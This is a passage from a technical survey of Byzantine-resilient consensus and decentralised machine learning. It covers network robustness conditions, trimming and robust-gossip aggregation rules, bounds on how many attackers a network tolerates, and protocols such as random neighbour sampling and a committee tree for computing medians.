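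In the example with A, B and C, suppose C broadcasts the value 2. A discards C's 2 but keeps B's 1, so it moves from 0 to 0.5. B discards both A's 0 and C's 2, so it stays at 1. Whatever value C broadcasts, at least one of the two honest participants moves towards the other. By contrast, when C could send 0 to A and 1 to B, each honest participant discarded the other's value and kept C's false one.

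To use the rule, a participant needs to know only its neighbours and f. The number f can limit the attackers in the whole network or just those in each honest participant's neighbourhood. The neighbourhood limit can allow many more attackers in total. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a family of networks that includes one with 40 participants. Thirty of them all have links to each other, and each of the other ten has links to three of the thirty, with no overlap. If all ten are Byzantine, every honest participant has only one Byzantine neighbour, so trimming with f = 1 withstands all ten. But two attackers among the thirty would break the limit, because every other member of that group would have two Byzantine neighbours.

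### A well-connected network on which trimming fails

Suppose ten participants form two groups of five. Each participant is linked to the other four in their group and to one partner in the other group, and no two participants share a partner. An attacker would have to remove five participants to cut this network in two.

If one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, trimming with f = 1 keeps them there forever, even though no participant is Byzantine. Each participant receives four values equal to its own and one that differs, and it discards the one that differs. Pirani and colleagues give this example for any even number of participants. With 1,000 participants, disconnecting the network would require removing 500 of them, yet trimming still fails.

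Vaidya and colleagues found the same problem in hypercubes, a popular layout for parallel computers. A ten-dimensional hypercube has 1,024 participants with ten neighbours each. It can be split into two halves so that each participant has only one neighbour in the other half, so trimming fails even when f = 1.

### Robust graphs

Trimming fails here because every member of both groups has few neighbours outside its own group. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-empty groups with no member in common, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The two groups need not include everyone. The network of ten is only 1-robust because each member of its two halves has at most one neighbour in the other half.

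Sundaram and Gharesifard proved that (2f + 1)-robustness is enough for honest participants to agree by trimming, even if attackers send different messages to different neighbours and the limit of f attackers applies to each neighbourhood rather than the whole network. If a participant has 2f + 1 neighbours outside its group, f of them may be attackers and it may ignore the values of another f, but at least one honest value from outside still influences it. In every round, at least one honest participant can therefore influence all the others, directly or through intermediaries.

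Two groups can also fail to agree because the few members with enough outside neighbours are themselves Byzantine. (r, s)-robustness deals with this possibility. For any two non-empty groups with no member in common, it requires at least one of the following:

- Every member of one group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
- Every member of the other group has at least r neighbours outside that group.
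- At least s members of the two groups together have r or more neighbours outside their own group.

With s = 1, (r, s)-robustness is the same as r-robustness. If the whole network has at most f attackers and all of them broadcast, trimming guarantees agreement exactly when the graph is (f + 1, f + 1)-robust.

To see why this condition is necessary, suppose it fails for two groups. Each group then has a member with at most f outside neighbours, and at most f members of the two groups have more than f. Suppose those better-connected members are the attackers, everyone in one group starts at 0, everyone in the other starts at 10, and all remaining participants start in between. If the attackers never change their values, each honest member of the two groups discards everything from outside its group, so the honest members of one group stay at 0 and those of the other stay at 10.

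| Attackers | Condition on the network | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| At most f in total, all broadcasting | (f + 1, f + 1)-robust | Yes, for W-MSR |
| At most f in each neighbourhood, with different messages to different neighbours | (2f + 1)-robust | No |
| At most f in total, with different messages to different neighbours | Four-group condition of Vaidya and colleagues, below | Yes, for every method that remembers only the current value |

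All three conditions are sufficient. Agreement is possible in some networks that are not (2f + 1)-robust, but for every f above zero, 2f-robustness is not enough to guarantee it. The network may also change over time. Pirani and colleagues cite a result for robot teams that requires the links from a bounded period to form a (2f + 1)-robust graph together, even if the links in any single round are not sufficient.

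### The exact condition for directed networks

Vaidya and colleagues consider directed networks, where a link may carry messages in only one direction. Divide the participants into four groups in any way such that F has at most f members, L and R each have at least one, and C contains everyone else. For every such division, at least one of two things must be true:

- Some member of L has at least f + 1 incoming links from C and R together.
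- Some member of R has at least f + 1 incoming links from C and L together.

Suppose neither is true for some division. Let the members of F be Byzantine, and let everyone in L start at 0, everyone in R at 10, and everyone in C somewhere in between. The members of F send −1 to L, 11 to R, and a value between 0 and 10 to C.

A member of L then receives −1 from the attackers, 0 from its own group, and at most f values from C and R. Its new value must be at least 0 if the senders of −1 are lying, and at most 0 if the senders from C and R are lying. The member cannot tell which group is lying, so it stays at 0. Members of R stay at 10 for the same reason, and the next round starts from the same position. This happens under any rule that uses only the current values.

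The condition is also sufficient. Vaidya and colleagues use a version of trimming that always discards the f highest and f lowest values received. Their proof splits the honest participants at the midpoint of their current range. The condition ensures that one half can spread its influence over the other. Someone in the other half has at least f + 1 links from the influencing half, moves towards it and joins it, then someone else does, until nobody is left. If this takes l rounds and the smallest weight in any average is α, the range shrinks at least by the factor

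1 − α^l/2.

This factor is below 1, so repeating the argument shows that the range converges to zero. But convergence can be extremely slow in the worst case. With α = 1/4 and l = 10, the range is guaranteed to shrink by only about one part in two million over ten rounds, though agreement may come much sooner.

In Part II of the same work, Vaidya and colleagues give an equivalent condition that is easier to picture. Whenever we remove up to f participants with all their links, and then up to f more incoming links from each remaining participant, the remaining network must have exactly one source component. A source component is a group whose members can all reach each other and receive nothing from outside the group. If there were two, neither would ever learn the other's values. The source component must also have at least f + 1 members, so it always outnumbers the attackers.

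#### How many links this takes

The condition implies that n exceeds 3f and, when f is above zero, that everyone has at least 2f + 1 incoming links, but these two requirements do not guarantee it. Suppose seven participants, numbered 0 to 6, sit in a circle, and each sends messages to the next five, so everyone hears from five others. With f = 2, both requirements hold. Now suppose 5 and 6 are Byzantine, and the rest are split into one group containing 0 and 2 and another containing 1, 3 and 4. For this split, the condition requires someone in one group to hear from at least three members of the other. Participants 0 and 2 each hear from only two members of the larger group, and nobody in the larger group can hear from three members of a group of two. The condition therefore fails, although each participant has just one fewer incoming link than in a complete network.

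A carefully chosen network can be much sparser. Vaidya and colleagues describe a core of 2f + 1 participants, all linked to each other, with everyone else linked to every core member. For 100 participants and f = 1, this takes 294 two-way links, compared with 4,950 in a complete network. The core concentrates traffic on three participants, but the honest participants can still agree if any one of the three is Byzantine.

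Requiring (2f + 1)-robustness can rule out networks that meet the exact condition. In a complete network of four participants, the trimming method of Vaidya and colleagues withstands one attacker, although the network is only 2-robust rather than 3-robust. If it is split into two pairs, each participant has only two neighbours outside their own pair. A complete network needs at least five participants to be 3-robust.

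The requirements are stricter when messages can be slow. Without a common clock, a participant that waits for every neighbour could wait forever for a Byzantine one, so it proceeds after hearing from all but f of them. The f neighbours it hasn't heard from may all be honest, and f of the messages it has received may still be false. For methods of this kind, n must exceed 5f and every participant needs at least 3f + 1 incoming links. With 20 participants, this lowers the limit from six attackers to three.

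### Agreement with more memory and computation

The two groups of five can agree with a more elaborate method. In *Byzantine Consensus in Directed Graphs*, Tseng and Vaidya (2012) study exact agreement on 0 or 1 without limiting what participants may remember. For networks with two-way links, they cite the classical result that agreement is possible if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1 and disconnecting the network requires removing more than 2f participants. The network of ten easily meets both requirements for f = 1.

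The second requirement works because participants can relay messages. If two participants are not neighbours, they are connected by at least 2f + 1 routes that share no intermediaries. Attackers can corrupt the message on at most f of these routes, so most copies are correct.

Honest participants in a directed network can sometimes agree with fewer links than they would need to send each other reliable messages. Tseng and Vaidya give an example with two groups of seven, in which everyone has links to all others in their own group but only four links run from each group to the other. With f = 2, reliable messages between the groups would need five separate routes, so neither group can reliably send messages to the other, but the honest participants can still agree.

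However, every participant must know the whole network, and the method takes a lot of computation. It goes through every set of at most f possible attackers and, for each set, every way of dividing the other participants into two groups that meets its condition. With 20 participants and one attacker, it needs more than five million passes. Trimming requires a more robust network but much less computation, and participants need to know only their own neighbours.

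### Why agreement on a whole model is harder

Participants can trim each of a model's parameters separately. On a (2f + 1)-robust graph, they then agree on every parameter, and each agreed value lies within the range of the honest starting values for that parameter. The agreed model therefore lies inside the box formed by these ranges.

The box can contain models that combine the honest ones badly. For the honest vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it includes (0, 0, 0), which trimming produced earlier, although no weighted average of the three equals it. A stricter goal is to stay within the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of their weighted averages with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

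Vaidya (2013), in *Iterative Byzantine Vector Consensus in Incomplete Graphs*, proved that an iterative method can guarantee this only if

n ≥ (d + 2)f + 1,

where d is the number of parameters. For d = 1, this is the familiar n ≥ 3f + 1.

An example with two parameters shows why. Suppose three honest participants start at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and one Byzantine participant sends each of them that participant's own vector back. The participant at (0, 0) knows that one of the others may be lying. If the participant at (1, 0) is lying, the new vector must lie on the line segment from (0, 0) to (0, 1). If the participant at (0, 1) is lying, it must lie on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The two segments meet only at (0, 0), so the participant there cannot move. The other two honest participants are stuck in the same way, so four participants are too few. Each additional parameter allows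 one more such corner, and each corner can hold f participants.

With a million parameters and one attacker, the formula requires 1,000,003 participants. For a language model with 72 billion parameters, it requires more than 72 billion participants. No training run could meet this requirement for a large model.

Vaidya's own method would also take a lot of computation. It uses Helge Tverberg's theorem that any (d + 1)f + 1 vectors can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. At least one of these groups contains no false vector, so the shared point lies within the honest hull. Each participant finds such a point for every set of (d + 1)f + 1 vectors it has received and averages these points with its own vector. Pirani and colleagues note that the required groupings are hard to compute in practice. For more than one parameter, Vaidya's necessary and sufficient conditions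 on the network differ, so his results don't settle which networks that meet only the necessary condition would work.

In training, the best joint model may lie outside the convex hull of the participants' individual minima, and a method that keeps the result within the hull would then rule it out. Suppose one participant's loss is 10x² + y², with its minimum at (0, 0), and another's is (x − 1)² + 10(y − 1)², with its minimum at (1, 1). The sum of the losses is smallest at about (0.09, 0.91), well away from the line between the two minima. The first loss depends mainly on x and the second mainly on y, so the best joint model has x close to its value at the first minimum and y close to its value at the second.

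### From agreement to optimisation

Reaching agreement does not train a model, because it only combines the values that participants start with. Sundaram and Gharesifard's method, local filtering, therefore adds a gradient step. In each round, every participant trims its neighbours' values, averages the rest with its own, and takes a gradient step to reduce its own loss. The step sizes must shrink towards zero so that the steps eventually stop pulling the participants apart, but their sum must be infinite so that the participants can move as far as necessary.

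The guarantee covers models with a single parameter and convex losses with bounded slopes. If the network meets either of the first two conditions in the table, against the attackers listed for that condition, the honest participants' values approach each other and the range of their individual optima. Trimming never raises the highest honest value. Once the honest participants nearly agree, if they are all above the highest individual optimum, every honest participant's gradient step moves its value down. The step sizes add up to infinity, so the values cannot remain above the range. The same argument applies to values below the range.

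This range can be wide. Suppose ten honest participants each have a loss of (x − a)²/2, with a = 0 for nine of them and a = 10 for the other. Their average loss is lowest at x = 1, but the guarantee allows any value from 0 to 10. At x = 10, the average loss is 40.5 above its minimum.

If these ten are the only participants and the method allows for one attacker, the guarantee requires the answer to be 0, because the participant at 10 might be lying about its loss. This raises the average loss by 0.5 even though nobody attacks, which illustrates the conflict between optimality and resilience discussed earlier.

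Counting attackers only within each neighbourhood allows more of them, but makes the result less accurate when everyone is honest. In the network of 40, suppose all participants are honest, the thirty mutually linked ones have their optimum at 0, and the other ten have theirs at 8. The best common value is 2. But the method is designed to withstand ten attackers in exactly those ten positions, so it has to return 0, and a quarter of the honest participants have no influence on the result.

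#### Values that agree but never settle

The honest participants may also agree with each other while their values keep changing forever. Sundaram and Gharesifard simulated five participants who could all reach each other. Three had the loss x², one had (x − 9)², and the fifth was malicious. The method used f = 1.

The attacker first copied the three participants with their optimum at 0. These three discarded the fourth participant's value as too extreme, and all the honest values drifted towards 0. When the fourth was close enough, the attacker switched to a value above the fourth's. The three then discarded the attacker's value and used the fourth's, so all the honest values drifted towards a compromise between 0 and 9. The attacker then went back to copying the three.

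Both conditions of the theorem held, as the honest participants stayed close together and within the range from 0 to 9. The steps kept shrinking, but their sizes add up to infinity, so the remaining steps were always enough for another swing. Sundaram and Gharesifard omitted the formal proof but called it straightforward. Because the values kept swinging, an operator who waited for them to settle would wait forever, and one who stopped at a fixed time would get a result that depended partly on the attacker's schedule.

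#### More than one parameter

Optimisation with several parameters needs further assumptions about the data or the network. Pirani and colleagues describe one method whose analysis assumes that all participants draw their data from the same distribution. The method updates parts of the model in turn and, with high probability, brings the honest participants to the best model for the whole distribution.

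Another method filters each participant's neighbours twice and makes no statistical assumptions about the data. It guarantees that the honest participants agree within a bounded region that contains the best common model if the graph is ((2d + 1)f + 1)-robust. With a million parameters and one attacker, the graph would have to be 2,000,002-robust. A complete network of n participants is at most about n/2-robust, because it can be split into two halves, so even a complete network would need more than four million participants. The condition is only sufficient, and Pirani and colleagues list weakening it as an open problem.

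### Agents that learn by trial and error

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment and learn from the rewards they receive. In one design without a server, each agent receives a private reward, and the team tries to maximise the average reward across agents. Neighbours repeatedly average the parameters of their models for predicting future rewards. Distributed training uses the same kind of agreement step, so a Byzantine agent can attack this design in the same ways.

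An attack similar to the earlier one with an invented loss is also possible here. Pirani and colleagues point out that such deception is possible whenever participants hold data that the others need, and private rewards are such data.

If agents trim each parameter separately on a (2f + 1)-robust graph, the averaging step stays within the box described above. This does not guarantee that they learn good behaviour, because the theorem about the range of individual optima covers only one parameter and convex losses. A neural network that predicts rewards has many parameters and a non-convex loss.

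Trimming also protects only against false messages. A Byzantine agent can still change the rewards of honest agents through its actions, for example by blocking a corridor that other robots need. The best behaviour for honest agents may therefore depend on what the Byzantine agent does, so a proof of convergence needs assumptions about how Byzantine agents may act as well as what they may send.

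## What can be proved for training large models over a sparse network?

The guarantees so far for sparse networks cover only training with a single parameter. Keeping a larger model inside the convex hull of the honest models requires more participants than parameters. Proofs for large models drop this condition and require only that the result stay near the average of the honest models.

The theorems in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, by El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021), allow non-convex losses, different data at each participant and messages that take arbitrarily long to arrive. However, every participant must be able to reach every other and verify who sent each message. The losses must be smooth and never negative, with a known limit on their starting values, and the sampling noise must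 have bounded variance.

### Averaging agreement

Suppose the h = n − f honest participants start with vectors that are at most Δ apart. A method achieves C-averaging agreement if, for any number N that the operator chooses,

- the honest outputs are at most Δ/2^N apart, and
- the average of the honest outputs is within CΔ of the average of the honest inputs.

For methods that use randomness, the same bounds apply to mean squared distances. A larger N brings the honest participants closer together but does not reduce C, so they may agree almost perfectly on a vector that is off by CΔ. In the earlier example with honest vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the answer (0, 0, 0) lies outside the convex hull, but it satisfies this definition if C is at least 0.41.

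El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that averaging agreement is equivalent to what they call collaborative learning, which requires the honest participants' models to end up within any chosen distance δ of each other. At the average of these models, the gradient of the average honest loss must also have length at most (1 + δ)CK, where K is the largest distance, over all θ, between two honest participants' true gradients at the same θ. Both requirements are again bounds on mean squares.

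A method for averaging agreement becomes a training algorithm if the participants repeat four steps:

1. Each participant computes a gradient at its own model.
2. The participants run averaging agreement on the gradients, with N close to log₂ t in round t, so their remaining differences shrink like 1/t.
3. Each participant takes a step using its agreed gradient.
4. The participants run averaging agreement on their models with N = 1, which halves the largest distance between them.

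Without the fourth step, small differences between the agreed gradients could add up until one participant's gradient was of little use for updating another's model. At the end, the participants use a shared random seed to pick one of the rounds, and each returns its model from that round. The number of rounds grows like 1/δ³, so halving δ takes eight times as many rounds.

The reverse construction turns any training algorithm into a method for averaging agreement. Participant j uses the loss ‖θ − xⱼ‖², where xⱼ is its starting vector. The gradients of two such losses differ by twice the distance between the starting vectors, so K = 2Δ. At the average model, the norm of the average loss's gradient is twice the distance from that model to the average of the starting vectors. The training guarantee therefore keeps that distance below (1 + δ)CΔ, so any limit on averaging agreement is also a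 limit on training.

### How small C can be

Without a common clock, no method can guarantee a C below 2f/h. Suppose three of 20 participants are Byzantine. No participant can wait for more than 17 messages, because three participants might never send any. Eleven honest participants start at 0 and six start at 1. The Byzantine participants claim to be at 0, and the network delays messages from three of the honest participants at 1.

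Each honest participant at 0 then sees 14 zeros and three ones. It cannot rule out that the ones are lies and that every honest participant started at 0, in which case the only correct answer is 0. These participants must therefore stay at 0, and the other honest participants must move to 0 for the group to agree. The honest average was 6/17 and Δ was 1, so C is at least 6/17, which is 2f/h.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two algorithms. In the first, minimum-diameter averaging, a participant searches the q vectors it received for the q − f that lie closest together, averages them, and repeats this over several rounds. This algorithm requires n ≥ 6f + 1, and the search takes time exponential in q. The second is a faster variant that drops the f vectors farthest from the participant's own, but it requires n ≥ 7f + 1.

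The other algorithm uses reliable broadcast, in which participants relay the messages they receive so that no two honest participants accept different vectors from the same Byzantine participant. Each participant then applies the trimmed mean. This algorithm tolerates as many attackers as any method can here (n ≥ 3f + 1), but its constant C is 4f/√h.

| Participants | Byzantine | Lower limit on C | C for minimum-diameter averaging | C for broadcast and trimmed mean |
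|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.22 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.35 | 3.97 | 2.91 |

A guarantee with a constant C above 1 is of little use, because a participant gets a better bound by training alone. When its own gradient reaches zero, no other honest gradient at that point is longer than K, so the average honest gradient is at most K. Training together with C = 4 guarantees a common model, but the bound on its gradient is four times worse. With 100 participants, the trimmed-mean algorithm already has a constant above 1 at three attackers, although its proof covers 33.

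The error also scales with K. With one attacker among 100, minimum-diameter averaging limits the gradient to about 0.3 when K = 10 and about 32 when K = 1,000. The theorem requires K to be finite over all θ, so it doesn't cover the regression example with gradients θ and 0, which a uniform bound G also excluded. If all honest data come from one distribution, the true gradients are the same, and a simpler algorithm without agreement on gradients makes the error as small as desired.

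El-Mhamdi and colleagues also measured how much their algorithms slowed the training of image classifiers on ten machines, with f = 1. For the larger models, minimum-diameter averaging slowed training by a factor of at most 1.7 in the version for similar data and nearly three times as much in the version for different data. The trimmed-mean algorithm was more than ten times slower than plain averaging. Training slowed more for small models, because the extra messages congested connections that plain averaging had barely used. The number of messages also becomes a problem in larger groups. With 1,000 participants, one exchange between all pairs takes 999,000 messages.

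### Adding up differences between neighbours

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2025), in *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, prove guarantees for networks in which participants have only some of the possible links, but their main results assume synchronous rounds. They start from gossip, in which participants average by repeated exchange with direct neighbours. Participant i replaces its model xᵢ with

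xᵢ − η Σⱼ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where the sum runs over its neighbours, wᵢⱼ is the weight of a link and η is a step size. The robust version replaces the sum with a function F that limits the effect of false differences.

Applying a robust rule to the neighbours' models instead would give a biased result even without attackers. Suppose A, B and C form a chain and have the models 3, 0 and 0, whose average is 1. If each participant repeatedly replaces its model with the mean of its own and its neighbours' models, all three models converge to 6/7, because B's model is included in three means and each of the others in only two. With the formula above, unit weights and η = 1/3, the models become 2, 1 and 0 after one step. Their average is still 1, because the two participants on each link use the same difference with opposite signs.

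A robust rule for models estimates the average of a neighbourhood, which on a sparse network can be far from the average of all honest models. A robust sum of differences estimates the right step. Gaucher and colleagues call F a (b, ρ)-robust sum if, for any differences zⱼ and any set S of neighbours that leaves out a total weight of at most b,

‖F − Σ_{j∈S} wⱼzⱼ‖² ≤ ρb × Σ_{j∈S} wⱼ‖zⱼ‖².

Here b limits the total weight of any honest participant's Byzantine neighbours, which is their number when all weights are one. Like the coefficient κ, ρ describes the rule and requires no assumptions about the data. But κ measures the error relative to the spread of the honest vectors around their mean, while ρ measures it relative to their distances from the participant's own model.

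The rule CS₊ is a clipped sum. With unit weights, it shortens every difference longer than the 2b-th longest to that length, then adds them all. Suppose b = 1 and a participant computes the differences 1, 2, 2, 3 and a false 100. The second longest is 3, so the 100 counts as 3 and the sum is 11. The honest differences sum to 8, and plain gossip would have used 108. At least b of the 2b longest differences are honest, so the false ones together cannot add more than b honest ones would.

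CS₊ has ρ = 2. Discarding the b longest differences and summing the rest gives ρ = 4. A version of clipping achieves the best possible value, ρ = 1, but using it requires knowing which neighbours are honest. In 2025, Gaucher and colleagues left open whether a practical rule could also achieve ρ = 1.

### How many Byzantine neighbours a network can tolerate

What can be proved depends on how well the honest participants are connected. The Laplacian matrix of their network has each participant's total link weight on the diagonal and −wᵢⱼ everywhere else. Its second-smallest eigenvalue μ₂, the algebraic connectivity, is small when the network is easy to cut in two and zero when the network is in separate pieces. The largest eigenvalue is μ_max.

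Let V be the sum of the squared distances between the honest models and their mean, and let D be the sum of wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over all honest links. Then D is always at least μ₂V. Without attackers, a gossip step with η ≤ 1/μ_max lowers V by at least ηD. The squared errors of a robust sum add up to at most 2ρbD, because each link counts once for each of its two ends, and they can offset the progress by at most η/μ₂ times that amount. So

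new V ≤ V − η(1 − 2ρb/μ₂)D ≤ (1 − η(μ₂ − 2ρb))V.

The honest models are guaranteed to move closer together if 2ρb < μ₂. For CS₊, which has ρ = 2, this means 4b < μ₂, and for a rule with ρ = 1 it means 2b < μ₂.

Conversely, Gaucher and colleagues proved that if 2b ≥ μ₂, no algorithm can guarantee on every network with these values that the honest models get closer to their original average. The proof adapts the three-participant argument from the previous section by replacing each participant with a fully linked group of m. Each member also has k links to each of the other two groups. One group is Byzantine and tells each honest group that it agrees with that group, so neither can safely move. For the honest participants, μ₂ = 2k and b = k, so 2b = μ₂.

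Having many honest neighbours does not help in this example. With m = 1,000 and k = 8, every honest participant has 1,007 honest neighbours and eight Byzantine ones, but 999 of the honest neighbours belong to its own group and send it information it already has. The number of links between groups is what matters. For any split of the honest participants of a network with unit weights into two halves, μ₂ is at most twice the average number of links from a participant to the other half. The condition 2b < μ₂ therefore requires that average to be greater than b.

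The table applies both conditions to networks with unit weights, including two on which trimming failed earlier.

| Honest participants | μ₂ | Most Byzantine neighbours under 2b < μ₂ | Under 4b < μ₂, for CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13, all linked to each other | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Two fully linked groups of 13, with eight links from each participant to the other group | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Two fully linked groups of five, with one link from each participant to the other group | 2 | 0 | 0 |
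| 1,024 in a ten-dimensional hypercube | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 in a ring | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen honest participants who can all reach each other can in principle tolerate six Byzantine neighbours, since the Byzantine share must stay below one third. CS₊ tolerates three, because on complete networks it needs fewer than one fifth of the participants to be Byzantine. This is still much better than some earlier results. One condition that Gaucher and colleagues cite, 8b√h ≤ μ₂, would not allow even one Byzantine neighbour here.

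The ring tolerates no attackers, and larger weights would not help because they increase b as much as μ₂. A single attacker linked to all 20 nodes is a real threat. The ring also fails the four-group condition of Vaidya and colleagues, because if it is cut into two arcs, no node has more than one neighbour in the other arc.

Slow messages make the requirement stricter. If participants proceed without waiting for neighbours with a total weight of up to b, the proof for CS₊ needs 8b < μ₂. The 13 honest participants then tolerate one Byzantine neighbour instead of three.

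Gaucher and colleagues caution that a particular network may tolerate more than μ₂ suggests, since the converse is only that some network with the same values fails. One example is the network of 100 from the previous section, in which everyone has links to a core of three. If one core member is Byzantine, the honest participants have μ₂ = 2 and b = 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. They can still agree by trimming, but the value they agree on, though within the range of their starting values, may be far from the average.

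### Agreement on the wrong model

With a server, one aggregation gives everyone the same model. Gossip needs many steps, and the attackers can shift the honest average a little in each. Let φ = 2ρb/μ₂ measure the strength of the attack, and let ψ = μ₂/μ_max, which is called the spectral gap and is small for large, sparse networks. With η = 1/μ_max, each step multiplies the variance of the honest models by at most 1 − ψ(1 − φ), so it converges to zero. The squared shift of the honest average can meanwhile grow to at most

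4φ / (ψ(1 − φ)²) × the initial variance.

When the same 13 fully linked honest participants use CS₊ with one Byzantine neighbour, the mean squared distance of their models from the original average after one step is at most 0.31 times the initial variance. By the third step, the bound on the shift alone exceeds the initial variance. In the limit, a slightly sharper version of the formula gives a bound of 1.55 times that variance. The honest participants then agree completely, but they may be farther from the original average than they were, on average, before the first step.

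With three Byzantine neighbours, a single step is guaranteed to reduce the error by only 8%, and the bound on the final shift is about 600 times the initial variance. This bound adds up the worst case of every step, so the actual shift may be much smaller. An operator can limit the shift with a smaller η or fewer steps, but the models will then differ more.

### Training with robust gossip

In the training algorithm of Gaucher and colleagues, each participant computes a gradient on a small batch, applies momentum, takes a step, and exchanges models with its neighbours. The convergence theorem assumes smooth losses, sampling noise with bounded variance and a uniform bound G on heterogeneity. The losses may be non-convex, and the number of parameters doesn't affect how many attackers the method tolerates.

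With one exchange per gradient, the squared gradient, averaged over the rounds, falls to a floor of order

G² / (ψ²(1 − φ)²).

This floor does not go to zero as the attack strength φ goes to zero. If participants instead make on the order of 1/(ψ(1 − φ)) exchanges per gradient, up to a logarithmic factor, the floor for a weak attack is about φG²/ψ. With φ = ψ = 0.1 and constants left out, this takes about eleven exchanges per gradient and lowers the floor from about 120G² to slightly more than G². Both floors depend on the shape of the network, unlike the error floor with a server, and ψ is only 0.024 for the ring of 20.

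Collecting more data does not necessarily reduce the harm attackers do. Ye, Sun and Ling (2025), in *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity*, studied the difference between a model's loss on unseen data and its loss on the training examples. They found that attacks increase this difference by an amount that depends on how heterogeneous the data are but not on the number of examples. In the theorems of Yin and colleagues, where all honest data came from one distribution, the attackers' influence vanished as each participant's data set grew. The analysis by Ye, Sun and Ling requires the honest participants to form a connected network and, to simplify the results, assumes that some model fits the data perfectly.

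Gaucher and colleagues also designed an attack for sparse networks, called spectral heterogeneity. The eigenvector for μ₂ shows where a network is easiest to divide, and the attackers use it to push the honest models on the two sides apart. An older attack, dissensus, is designed to increase disagreement only at the next exchange, whereas the spectral attack accounts for the many exchanges that follow.

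The spectral attack was tested on a digit classifier with the two groups of 13 from the table. It did more damage to three defences, including ClippedGossip and the rule that discards the longest differences, than the dissensus and "a little is enough" attacks did. CS₊ withstood all the attacks well. The size of the spectral attack's advantage is uncertain because the digit task is easy and each training result came from a single random seed. The network also favours this kind of attack because it has an obvious place to split, between the two groups.

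### Choosing neighbours at random

When all participants can reach one another, they can save messages by each contacting only a few others at a time. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) proposes a method in which each honest participant requests models from s randomly chosen others in every round and combines them with its own using a robust aggregation rule. Participants accept only the models they have requested, so attackers cannot flood everyone with false ones. With 100 participants and s = 15, a round takes 1,500 model transfers, compared with 9,900 if every participant requested models from all the others.

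The number of Byzantine participants in a sample varies by chance, so the rule must withstand the largest number, f̂, that appears in any honest participant's sample during the run. El Mrini and colleagues proved that if s grows like the logarithm of n, then with high probability the Byzantine share of every sample stays of the same order as the share in the network. If 10% of 100,000 participants are Byzantine and the run lasts 200 rounds, their formula gives s = 683 for a probability of 99%. For a million participants, it gives s = 752.

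In their simulations of a network of 100,000, a sample size of 30 was enough to keep an honest majority in every sample. That leaves little margin, since the 90,000 honest participants each draw 200 samples, and by direct calculation about one run in 15 would contain a sample with a Byzantine majority.

Their convergence theorem holds with high probability over the sampling and again assumes a uniform G. Its floor is of order (f̂ + 1)/(s + 1) × G² and has no term for the shape of a network. However, the proof requires the sum of κ and 1/(number of honest models in the sample) to stay below about 1/6. Even with the best possible κ, an honest majority is far from sufficient, because fewer than one eighth of the models in a sample may be Byzantine.

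The experiments went well beyond that range. With ten Byzantine participants among 100 and s = 15, the defence allowed for seven false models out of 16, and the digit classifier still reached very high accuracy under three attacks. On small colour photographs, with three Byzantine participants among 20, samples of six gave an accuracy close to 75%, about the same as when each participant contacted all 19 others. The theorem therefore does not explain these results, and a stronger attack might lower the accuracy.

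El Mrini and colleagues state that they assume any participant can contact any other equally easily. Their method uses fewer links at any moment but still needs every link to be available. It also needs a trustworthy list of participants to sample from, because an attacker who registers extra participants appears in more samples.

### A tree of committees

*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) organises the participants into a tree of small committees that together compute an approximate coordinate-wise median while keeping individual updates secret. At the start, the honest participants agree on a random string, which determines who sits on each committee and who reports to it. Committee size grows logarithmically with n.

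The root committee finds the median of each parameter through a series of counts. In each count, it announces a threshold, and every participant reports 1 if its value is at or below the threshold and 0 otherwise. Participants split their reports into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Committees check that each report is 0 or 1, add up the reports and pass the totals up the tree. The root adds random noise to protect privacy, then raises or lowers the threshold for the next count.

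Suppose the values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and a false 100, and ignore the noise. At a threshold of 4, the count is four out of five, so the median is at most 4. At 2, the count is only two, so the median is above 2. At 3, the count is three, so the median is at most 3. Further steps approach 3. The attacker can change each count by at most one, however large a value it claims.

Without the privacy noise, the squared error of the result is at most

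2(n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f) × the honest variance,

plus a small term for stopping the search at a finite precision. With 20 participants, four of them Byzantine, the factor is 5.3. This bound holds for any values within the announced search range, but like κ it is relative to the honest variance.

Large differences between participants' data also hurt the method in practice. Touat and colleagues tested the median without the committees, with 100 participants, 25 of them Byzantine, under the "fall of empires" attack. The digit classifier reached 97% accuracy when data was nearly uniform across participants, but only 18% when it was very uneven, with about half the participants having at least three quarters of their examples from one class. On small colour photographs, the corresponding accuracies were 57% and 11%.

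The amount of data each participant exchanges grows slowly with the size of the network, but it is already very high with 1,000 participants. Touat and colleagues estimate that, when 10% of participants are Byzantine, finding the median of a single number in ten steps requires the busiest participant to exchange 392 gigabytes in a network of 1,000 and 1.99 terabytes in a network of a million. Generating the privacy noise accounts for almost 90% of the 1.99 terabytes. Exchanging even a tenth as much data for each parameter would rule out training a model with millions of parameters.

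The committees require that fewer than a quarter of the participants be Byzantine, that messages arrive within a known time, and that digital keys establish who sent them. The attacker must also choose which participants to control before the tree is built. Because the same tree is used in every round, an attacker who could take over machines later could succeed by taking over enough of the root committee.

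Random sampling and the tree still require an assumption about the network. Instead of requiring the existing links to meet some condition, they let the protocol choose who talks to whom, so there must be a route between any two participants it may choose. Computers on the internet can often meet this requirement, but robots with short-range radios cannot, so they have to rely on conditions such as r-robustness or a sufficiently large μ₂ for the links they have.

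## Can an operator check whether the assumptions hold?

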